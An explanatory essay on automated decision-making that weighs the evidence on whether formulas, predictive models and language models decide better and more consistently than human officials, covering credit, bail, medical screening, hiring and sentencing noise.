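# The case for and against automated decision-making

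## What an automated decision is and how computers came to make them

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to decide, formally or in practice, what happens to a person or a case. Public bodies use it to work out who qualifies for a pension or housing help. Banks use it to grant credit and set interest rates, and employers use it to sort job applications. Some programs apply a short list of written rules, others use formulas fitted to past cases, and some recent ones read and write ordinary language. Supporters expect more accurate and more uniform decisions at lower cost. Critics object that people lose the chance to get an explanation or an exception, and that a single mistake can affect far more people.

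Part of the disagreement comes from the word "decision". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses it for any output of an algorithm. That definition is convenient, but it would include a weather forecast. A narrower one works better here. A decision about a person is a choice, backed by some authority, that changes what that person gets, owes or may do. If a computer's output settles the choice and no person has a meaningful part in it, the decision is solely automated, a category with its own legal test in Europe. If the computer gives a score or recommendation and a person chooses, this is usually called decision support.

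### Four steps in one decision

When a bank considers a loan, for example, it gathers facts about the applicant's pay, debts and past repayments, and uses them to predict how likely the applicant is to default. It weighs that chance against what it stands to gain or lose, then pays out the loan or sends a refusal.

Predicting how likely an outcome is differs from weighing how much it matters, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a bank earns 500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,500 on one that fails. If p is the chance of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 500 is more than p × 4,500, which means when p is below 10%. The bank therefore refuses an applicant with a 14% risk. If the bank also counts 1,000 for the benefit to a borrower who repays, the cut-off rises to 1,500 out of 6,000, or 25%, and the same applicant gets the loan even though her predicted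 risk is still 14%.

Many official decisions involve no forecast. Whether a widow qualifies for a pension depends on what is already true of her, so deciding means establishing the facts and applying the law to them.

A computer can take over any one step and leave the others to people. A tax office can receive wage records electronically while an inspector does everything else. A credit score automates the prediction. Doctors can examine patients and grade their need, and a program can then turn the grades into places on a waiting list. This automates only the weighing. A judge can set a fine that a payment system then collects.

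The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. In work of that period, an operator could let the computer unscrew a nut and get the controls back once the nut came free. The scale, in the form that engineers now usually cite, has ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always reports afterwards at 7, reports only on request at 8, and at 9 reports only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The move from level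 5 to level 6 changes the effect of doing nothing, since a busy official who ignores her screen blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

A single number turned out to be too coarse to describe a system's level of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These closely match the four steps of the loan, though "analysis" covers more than prediction. Each function can be automated to a different level. A bank may collect credit records and compute scores with no human help, leave the choice to a clerk, and pay out automatically once she has chosen. They also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The clerk, for example, used to assess borrowers and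 now checks scores.

### Three ways of reaching an output

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Suppose a heating grant goes to anyone aged 66 or over with a yearly income under 12,000. The program checks each applicant's age and income against those limits. A 70-year-old with an income of 11,900 gets the grant and one with 12,100 does not, and anyone who can read the conditions can see why. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to capture specialists' knowledge the same way in what they called expert systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports two weaknesses. The rules treated people as, for instance, either old or not old, although age is a matter of degree, and collecting the specialists' knowledge took a lot of time and money.

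To build a predictive model, people give a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program finds the formula. Developers of a spam filter give it messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the program finds which phrases and sending addresses go with each label. A credit model works the same way. A made-up example might start from −3, add 0.8 for each missed payment in the past year and subtract 0.1 for each year in the current job, then convert the total x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Someone with two missed payments and four years in the job would score −1.8, which is a 14% chance of default. With only one missed payment, the chance would be 7%.

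Somebody still has to choose the cut-off and what the formula predicts. People roughly agree on what spam is, but a company that wants software to find good employees must first decide whether "good" means selling the most or never arriving late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that choosing punctuality could count against poorer applicants who live far from work.

A language model is a predictive model that predicts text. Suppose a housing officer gives it a tenant's letter and asks whether the tenant reports a loss of income. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, say 85% for "yes" and 14% for "no". The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, the same letter will sometimes get the opposite answer. The model can answer without anyone having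 written a condition about income or fitted the model to earlier tenancy cases.

Working systems often combine the three. A language model can extract the income figure from a letter, a predictive model can use it to estimate a risk, and a written rule can compare that estimate with a cut-off.

### The clerk who never disagrees

Even when decision support seems to leave a decision with a person, it can be unclear whether the person is really making it. For example, a bank clerk might be allowed to depart from the credit score whenever she sees reason to, but never have done so in years of work.

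On paper the clerk decides, since she has the authority and signs. Yet anyone could tell from the score alone whether an application would succeed. Her record doesn't settle whether she is really deciding. A clerk who reads every file, forms her own view and happens to agree with the score would have the same record as one who just looks at the number and signs, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The two would differ in how they treat a file with a plainly wrong score, such as one that belongs to another customer of the same name. A bank could test a clerk by planting a few such files. If she lets them through, the score determines the result in practice, and the decision is automated even though she signs it.

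The length of the record is also evidence of whether the clerk reads the files. Suppose a careful clerk would disagree with the score on one file in a hundred, independently of the other files. She would have about a 37% chance of agreeing with the score on all of 100 files, so the bank can learn very little from a short record with no disagreements. Her chance of agreeing on all of 2,000 files is about two in a billion. A long record with no disagreements therefore suggests that nobody is reading the files, unless the score is so good that a careful clerk would almost never disagree with it.

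One could also answer that neither of them decides, because the managers did so when they set the cut-off. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes a related point that whenever an AI system makes a decision, an organisation has chosen to use it for that task. This is right about who is responsible, but the managers set a policy for thousands of applicants and never saw this one, and what happened to her still followed from the output.

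American officials face a version of this puzzle. In 2024 the Biden administration required federal agencies to flag AI uses that affect rights or safety if the output would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with a test of whether the output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Washington research institute Brookings, found that 32 uses flagged in 2024 later lost their flag. In more than half of those cases, the stated reason was that the output was not the principal basis. The 32 include machine-learning tools that sort threats at FBI field offices.

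In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, said that whether a system is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell". She would rather ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. Her test would cover systems used by careful clerks as well as careless ones, but that may be acceptable because agencies have a strong incentive to describe their own clerks as careful.

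### Three roles

Deciding about people is one of three roles computers play. They also organise what people do, such as when software assigns drivers to deliveries or nurses to shifts. And they order the information people get, as search engines, social media feeds and spam filters do.

These decisions affect people in different ways. A loan refusal happens once, on a particular date, and usually comes with a letter. A shift plan affects the same worker week after week. A ranking system (software that scores items and orders them for a reader) rarely refuses anybody anything, but it puts one item above another an enormous number of times, and these small decisions can add up to large effects. The roles also overlap. Software that sorts 400 job applications is ordering information for the recruiter, but it has probably also decided the outcome for the applicant ranked 350th.

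Older definitions of automation fit the third role badly. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. That covers the loan and the shift plan, but not the separate front pages composed for each of a billion readers, because human editors never did that work.

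### What became cheap enough to delegate

Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines, which the US government used for the 1890 census, made it easy to count and sort records. An office could now find every card with a given mark without staff having to read them all, though the machines made no decisions about anyone.

In the early 1960s American Airlines and IBM moved seat reservations onto a central computer system, Sabre. This made it affordable to look up and change a single record immediately from a distant sales desk, and it gave the computer a small decision to make, whether a seat was still free to sell. Credit scoring spread over roughly the same period. With a table of points, a lender could estimate risk from an application form without a loan officer's interview. Welfare agencies followed as they computerised their files. Benefit law already consisted largely of conditions and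 amounts, so a program could apply a long rulebook to a claim for almost nothing. At first these programs did calculations for caseworkers, and later, in some places, they processed claims with no caseworker involved.

All of these needed people to write the rules, or to design the points table by hand or with simple statistics. Machine learning, which fits models to large sets of examples, made the rules easy to produce. In an early case from the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program from its past admission files. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program reproduced the earlier selectors' choices, including their bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Machine learning became common only in the 2010s, partly because far more data had become available.

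Language models have since reduced the work of reading documents such as letters and medical reports, which a person used to have to interpret before a program could use them. An agent, in the current sense, is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets its output trigger actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. Agents have therefore reduced the work of choosing the next step as well. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covered 11 agencies and found that their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Their total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110, so generative AI accounted for nearly half of the increase.

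### How common automated decisions are

No official body seems to publish a count of automated decisions. The closest substitute is the yearly inventory of AI uses from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Sources disagree on how fast the number is growing. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757, across 56 agencies, while Brookings gives a rise of 69% across 41 agencies. The percentages that Brookings reports for 2024 imply a total of about 2,130 uses that year, so the two apparently used different versions of the 2024 inventory. Some of the 15 agencies that Brookings did not count may have reported that they use no AI.

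Part of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it now includes research projects that it used to leave out, its spokeswoman told FedScoop. About 9% of all the listed uses have ended. Only 1,818, roughly half, are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026).

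The uses closest to decisions about people are those that agencies label "high-impact". Brookings counts 445 of them, or 12.3%. For more than 85% of those already deployed, agencies left out some of the required information about how they limit the risks. Another 110 uses are presumed high-impact under the rules, but agencies decided they were not.

Even a complete inventory would give little information about the number of decisions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists about thirty fields for agencies to fill in, but none is for the number of decisions a system is used in or the number of people it affects. A trial with ten users and a program that runs on every claim each count as one entry. The Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to tens of millions of people, listed 17 uses for delivering services and processing benefits.

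The inventory also omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do not report. Agencies may list twenty common uses only collectively, including sorting incoming email and summarising long reports, either of which can affect which case an official looks at first. They may also withhold entries from the public where the law allows. Brookings adds that the agencies report on themselves and that their reports omit whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, did with AI. Because the inventory covers artificial intelligence, old benefits software that only applies written conditions has no obvious place in it.

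It also doesn't cover banks, landlords or employers. Counting their automated decisions would be difficult because they may not know they are making them. Britain's data protection regulator looked at more than 30 employers and concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions.

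## Whether computers predict better than people

The oldest argument for automating decisions is about accuracy, and psychologists were making it before most offices had a computer. It has three premises: many decisions about people depend on a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay; formulas fitted to past cases predict better than experienced people do; and the better predictor should make the decision. The evidence for the second premise is strong, though less sweeping than supporters of formulas sometimes suggest. The third premise is harder to defend.

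### Decisions that turn on a prediction

A lender needs to know who will default, and a parole board needs to know who will commit another crime. Similarly, a doctor making a diagnosis estimates something that only a later test will confirm. The argument doesn't apply to decisions that involve no forecast, such as the widow's pension.

Even when a forecast matters, someone still has to weigh the outcomes, as a bank does when it sets its cut-off for loans. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In 1974, the Denver police wanted a hollow-point bullet, which they expected to be better at stopping a wounded person from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that it caused far worse injuries. Both sides turned to ballistics experts and argued for or against each bullet as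 a whole.

Two other psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how well each bullet achieved it. They put the first to the policymakers, who named stopping power, a low chance of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree how much each aim mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

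When Denver chose a police bullet, the experts could predict wounds, but they had no special knowledge of how to weigh an officer's safety against a suspect's. The city was lucky that one bullet was safer for both. A bail judge usually faces a harder choice, because she has to decide how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify keeping one more person in jail, and she can't work that out from a risk score.

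### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which started the modern debate. He used "clinical prediction" to mean that a person studies the facts and forms a judgment, and "statistical prediction" to mean that a formula or table combines the facts. He collected about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as students' grades and parole violations. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

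Grove and Meehl describe one of these studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades, as did an equation that used only high-school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both figures as well as interviews and further test results, but their predictions were no better than the equation's.

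Clinical psychologists were hostile to Meehl's book, according to Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Thirty years later, Meehl reviewed about 90 studies and found barely half a dozen that even weakly favored the clinician.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), now the standard count, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half, the two were about equally accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas' average advantage as 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by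 the usual conventions. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula can be preferable because running it costs much less than an hour of a clinician's time.

The formula doesn't have to be a good one. A regression, the usual statistical method, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes also tried putting all the facts on a common scale and giving them equal weight, making sure each counted in the right direction. The table shows how closely different predictions matched the outcome in four of his examples. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no guide to the outcome, and 1 means they match it perfectly.

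| Prediction task | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every example, and better than fitted weights in all but the psychiatric one. The amount of data probably explains much of this. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 test scores for each. The grades came from only 90 students, with 10 facts about each. With so few cases, a regression partly fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes thought fitted weights were worth using only with at least 15 or 20 cases per fact.

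Exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated facts on the same scale, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double give results that correlate at 0.80. Most of the gain comes from adding up several weak signals. If three facts each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their plain sum correlates with the outcome at 3 × 0.3 / √(3 + 6 × 0.2), or about 0.44, because their errors partly cancel.

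*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes a formula from Dawes that predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. In one study, only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded a set of features for each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. On this account, a formula replaces only the expert's work of combining the information.

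### Where experts hold their own

Dawes's claim covered cases in which the person and the formula work from the same recorded facts, but a doctor at a bedside has more information than that. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, reviewed 31 studies that tested diagnostic formulas against doctors' judgment of the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the formula and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, although in 9 of those 36 the formula also cleared more patients. In 8 other comparisons, the formula missed more diagnoses than the doctors did.

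One study in the review covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. A simple checklist caught 96% of the clots, compared with 71% for the doctors. But the checklist cleared only 24% of the patients, compared with 67% for the doctors, so relying on it would have meant scanning far more people. Sanders and colleagues think that most differences between formulas and doctors arise because they use different cut-offs for how much risk is worth investigating. In most of the comparisons, the doctors had also gathered their facts in a structured way, which may have improved their judgment.

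Formulas also need similar past cases. Mellers and colleagues contrast psychiatrists, who can draw on records of thousands of patients, with intelligence analysts who want to predict how the Syrian civil war will affect its neighbours. Other civil wars are few and differ a great deal. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, Mellers's team had no statistical model for most of the questions. It won by collecting forecasts from volunteers and combining them with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

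### Bail in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether a predictive model could make this choice better than New York City's judges. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

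The researchers fitted a model to some of the cases and tested it on others. It used the defendant's age, current charge and past record, but not race or sex, to predict each defendant's risk. The method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then simulated jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk, up to the number the judges had jailed.

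In a simulation of New York bail decisions, using a model to choose whom to jail cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates. The study used this measure because missing court was the only risk state law told judges to consider. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264 and released about 736, of whom about 112 missed court. The model could have reduced the number who missed court to about 84, or the number jailed to about 153. Violent crime and racial disparities in jailing also fell.

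The judges' treatment of the riskiest defendants is especially hard to justify. They released 48.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk. Of those released, 56% missed court and 63% were arrested again. General leniency can't explain these releases, because the judges also jailed many people with much lower predicted risks.

### The defendants whose behaviour nobody saw

These figures depend on what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free, which nobody observed. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 60 reoffend. If the judges had released all 100, anywhere from 12 to 52 might have reoffended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' choices determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

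Suppose judges release 60 people, 12 of whom reoffend, and a model also picks 60 people to release. Its picks include 45 people the judges released, 5 of whom reoffended, and 15 the judges jailed. No one knows how many of those 15 would have reoffended if released, so the model's total could be anywhere from 5 to 20. The data alone therefore don't show whether the model would have done better than the judges.

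Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record. If similar released defendants reoffended at a rate of 20%, the 15 would add 3 reoffenders, bringing the model's total to 8, compared with 12 for the judges. But judges also see defendants in person, and may have jailed some of the 15 because of something not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If 7 of the 15 would have reoffended, the model would do no better than the judges.

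Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Since all judges saw a similar mix of people, the researchers could compare them. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, the model can pick the 10 it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90 and jail them. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the stricter judge released, and their behaviour is all on record. In tests of this kind, the model cut missed court dates by as much as the stricter judges did while jailing only about half as many extra people.

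The method can show what happens when a model jails people whom a lenient judge released, but not what happens when it releases people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% include such releases, so they still depend partly on the assumption that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar files.

Dawes's own example has the same weakness. The Oregon faculty could rate only students whom the admissions committee had let in. The committee's scores for those students probably differed little, which makes any correlation with later success look lower. The comparison with the committee also covered just 23 students. The committee may therefore have predicted success better than its correlation of 0.19 suggests.

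No judge used the New York model, but courts elsewhere give judges risk scores. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cites several studies of real courts in which researchers argued that the scores did not substantially improve decisions. Judges can override a score, so these studies tested a different arrangement from the one in the simulation.

### Two trials of systems in use

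A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because it compares what happens under each arrangement. One of the largest is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Half the women had standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

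*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 detected by standard screening. It also required 44% fewer readings by radiologists and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers screening misses, which the trial measured by following the women it had cleared. The Lancet published those results in January 2026. In the two years after screening, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI-supported group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group (82 women against 93). That difference could easily be chance, but halving much of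 the reading work did not lead to noticeably more missed cancers. Because radiologists still decided whom to call back, the trial is good evidence for letting software direct their attention, but little evidence about screening without a radiologist.

*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter and others by an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and test scores and made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

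In this experiment, the computer interviewed the applicants and people chose among them, the reverse of what many people would expect, and it produced more hires who stayed. The result supports automating the collection of facts, which Dawes thought people did well. It doesn't show whether a formula would have chosen better from the same interviews, or how the rejected applicants would have performed, because the firm never employed them.

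### How predictable lives are

Social outcomes years ahead are much harder to predict than whether a patient has breast cancer or how a job applicant will talk to customers. A mammogram contains physical traces of the disease, and a few minutes of interview may reveal a good deal about the applicant's manner. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of predicting social outcomes, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and the organisers kept back some of the answers to score the predictions.

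The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers then ran an ordinary regression with four variables, three about the mother and one about how the family was doing when the child was nine. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than this regression.

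Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and a model with more cases or newer data might do better. But the result fits what Dawes found forty years earlier. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is within the range of his simple formulas. A more sophisticated method can't add much when the recorded facts contain little information about the outcome.

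Dawes disagreed that low accuracy was a reason to distrust formulas. A university dean told him that the formula's correlation with students' later ratings was only 0.4 and the committee's was 0.2, adding that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone thought the remaining 84% was predictable at all.

A formula's greater accuracy is a good reason to use it if the only alternative is a committee that makes the same predictions less well. But an institution can also decide without predicting. It could offer help to every family below an income limit, or hold a lottery among students who meet a basic standard. When two applicants' predicted chances differ by less than the formula's usual error, a lottery would lose very little accuracy, and neither applicant would have to hear that a computer had ranked them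 lower.

### Why a good prediction doesn't show what to do

Some decisions need only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) compares deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The umbrella decision requires knowing only whether it will rain, since an umbrella's effect is already known. The rain dance decision requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, and a weather forecast can't help with that.

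Bail decisions depend mostly on prediction, because the main immediate effect of jailing is clear. A defendant in jail can't miss court by running away, although people in jail can also lose their jobs and homes. Many other decisions depend on an effect that nobody has measured. For example, a college might have one student with an 80% risk of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 78%, and another with a 40% risk, which tutoring would lower to 20%. A perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first student higher, but tutoring would help the second ten times as much. To find that out, the college would have to tutor some students and compare them with similar students who weren't tutored.

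An accurate prediction can still lead to a harmful decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma did die less often, because doctors gave them intensive care straight away. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. Checking the model against more records from the same hospital would not have revealed the danger, since the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual care.

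*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, argues against using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them on that basis. It identifies seven recurring flaws and examines eight real systems for them. One flaw is that predicting an outcome is different from choosing the right action. Another is that models often predict a convenient substitute for what matters. No database records child abuse directly, so a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. The score therefore partly predicts the agency's own behaviour. Models can also fail when they are applied to a population unlike the one in their data, or when people learn what raises their score and adjust to it. The paper concludes that organisations should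 have to show that a system avoids these flaws before they use it.

Defenders can reply that officials suffer from most of the same flaws. A caseworker who decides which family to investigate is also making a prediction from past cases that reflect her agency's habits, and she has probably never measured whether her visits help. A model at least makes the target explicit, so other people can argue about it. Kleinberg and colleagues would accept part of the criticism, since they say machine learning is useful only when its users are clear about how a prediction relates to the decision. The defenders' reply works well against critics who want to hand the predicting back to the caseworker, but less well against those who think the agency should be studying which kinds of help work.

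*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that among people in New York summoned for minor offences, text message reminders cut missed court dates by 21% on average, and a clearer summons form cut them by 13%. A risk score could have ranked these people by how likely they were to miss court, but it wouldn't have shown that many of them only needed a reminder.

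## Whether computers treat like cases alike

A lender can predict defaults well on average and still give two identical applicants different answers because different clerks read their files. Another argument for automation is that people in the same position should get the same decision, and that officials who decide separately often give them different ones, whereas a fixed program gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. There is good evidence that officials are inconsistent in this way. Written rules and fitted formulas do give the same answer to the same facts, but language models don't always. Even a perfectly consistent program can apply an unfair standard to everyone.

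### Noise and bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use a bathroom scale to explain two kinds of error in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* A scale is biased if it reads too heavy on average, and noisy if it gives different readings when someone steps on it several times in a row. In decisions, bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that are alike.

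The same habit can count as bias or as noise. A judge who is always severe has a bias. In a court where half the judges are severe and half are lenient, her severity is also part of the court's noise, because a defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman limited the word "noise" to variability "where you don't want it". People don't mind if film critics disagree, but they expect a court or an insurer to be consistent.

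Statisticians often measure total error as the average squared mistake, which equals bias² + noise², where bias is the average mistake and noise is the standard deviation of the mistakes. Suppose an insurance claim is worth 1,000. If half the company's adjusters would pay 900 and half would pay 1,100, the bias is zero, the noise is 100 and the total error is 10,000. A program that always pays 1,100 has no noise but a bias of 100, so its total error is also 10,000. If it always paid 1,200, its total error would be 40,000. Removing noise therefore makes decisions more accurate only if any increase in bias² is smaller than the reduction in noise². Even when accuracy doesn't improve, removing noise makes decisions more equal, which claimants may value for its own sake.

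### How much officials disagree

In 1979, interviewers gave US federal judges short descriptions of 16 invented offenders and asked what sentence each should serve. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years. According to Kahneman and his co-authors, the sentences two random judges gave the same offender differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

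The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences between judges explained almost as much, about 44%. Of the total variation, 21% arose because some judges were harsher overall, and about 23% because judges reacted differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud.

Each description contained only seven facts. Kahneman and colleagues think real courtrooms must be noisier, because real cases are more complex. But Clancy and colleagues point out that the judges might disagree less if they knew more, and they treat their figures as a rough indication.

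Private companies have the same problem. In 2015, Kahneman and colleagues asked 48 underwriters at a large insurance company to price the same set of risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of their average price. If one asked for 7,250, for example, another might ask for 12,750. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43%, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that the company had been completely unaware of the problem. Only one underwriter normally prices each risk, so nobody sees what a second would have charged.

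Asylum decisions show even larger gaps. TRAC (2025), a research group that compiles US government records, found that one immigration judge in the San Francisco court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8% over the six years to August 2025. TRAC warns that a gap between cities need not mean bias, because judges in different cities hear different mixes of claims. That explanation is much weaker for two judges in the same court, although their caseloads may still differ somewhat.

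Some of the disagreement is about values. Clancy's interviewers also asked judges what they hoped a sentence would achieve. For an older first offender who had helped with a small fraud as a member of a criminal organisation, 38% wanted mainly to rehabilitate, 30% to deter other people and 26% to deter this offender. A program would give all such offenders the same sentence, but somebody would first have to choose between these aims on behalf of every judge.

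### What a fixed program removes

In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) accepts that algorithms raise legitimate doubts and can perpetuate discrimination, but argues that they eliminate noise, and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. A formula gives the same result for the same inputs on any day and in any office that uses it. On Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, Sunstein said that algorithms "spit out the same answer every time," though he conceded that they might still be biased or "ridiculous".

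Computers treat like cases alike only once someone has recorded the facts. Suppose one clerk processing heating grants counts a lodger's rent as income and her colleague doesn't. The program will treat identical applicants differently, and the clerks' disagreement will be harder to notice because it now happens at data entry.

There are also ways to reduce inconsistency without computers. Averaging independent judgments works well. The average of four adjusters' judgments has half the noise of a single adjuster's, though it costs four times as much. Binding guidelines work too. When US federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges did, according to Big Brains. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the gap doubled. Judges had hated the mandatory version because it stopped them from responding to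 the person in front of them.

Language models can give different answers to identical cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases, giving them the facts and both sides' arguments and asking who should win. When a question was repeated word for word, the models sometimes changed their answers, even though the researchers had set them to pick the most probable next fragment of text every time instead of choosing at random.

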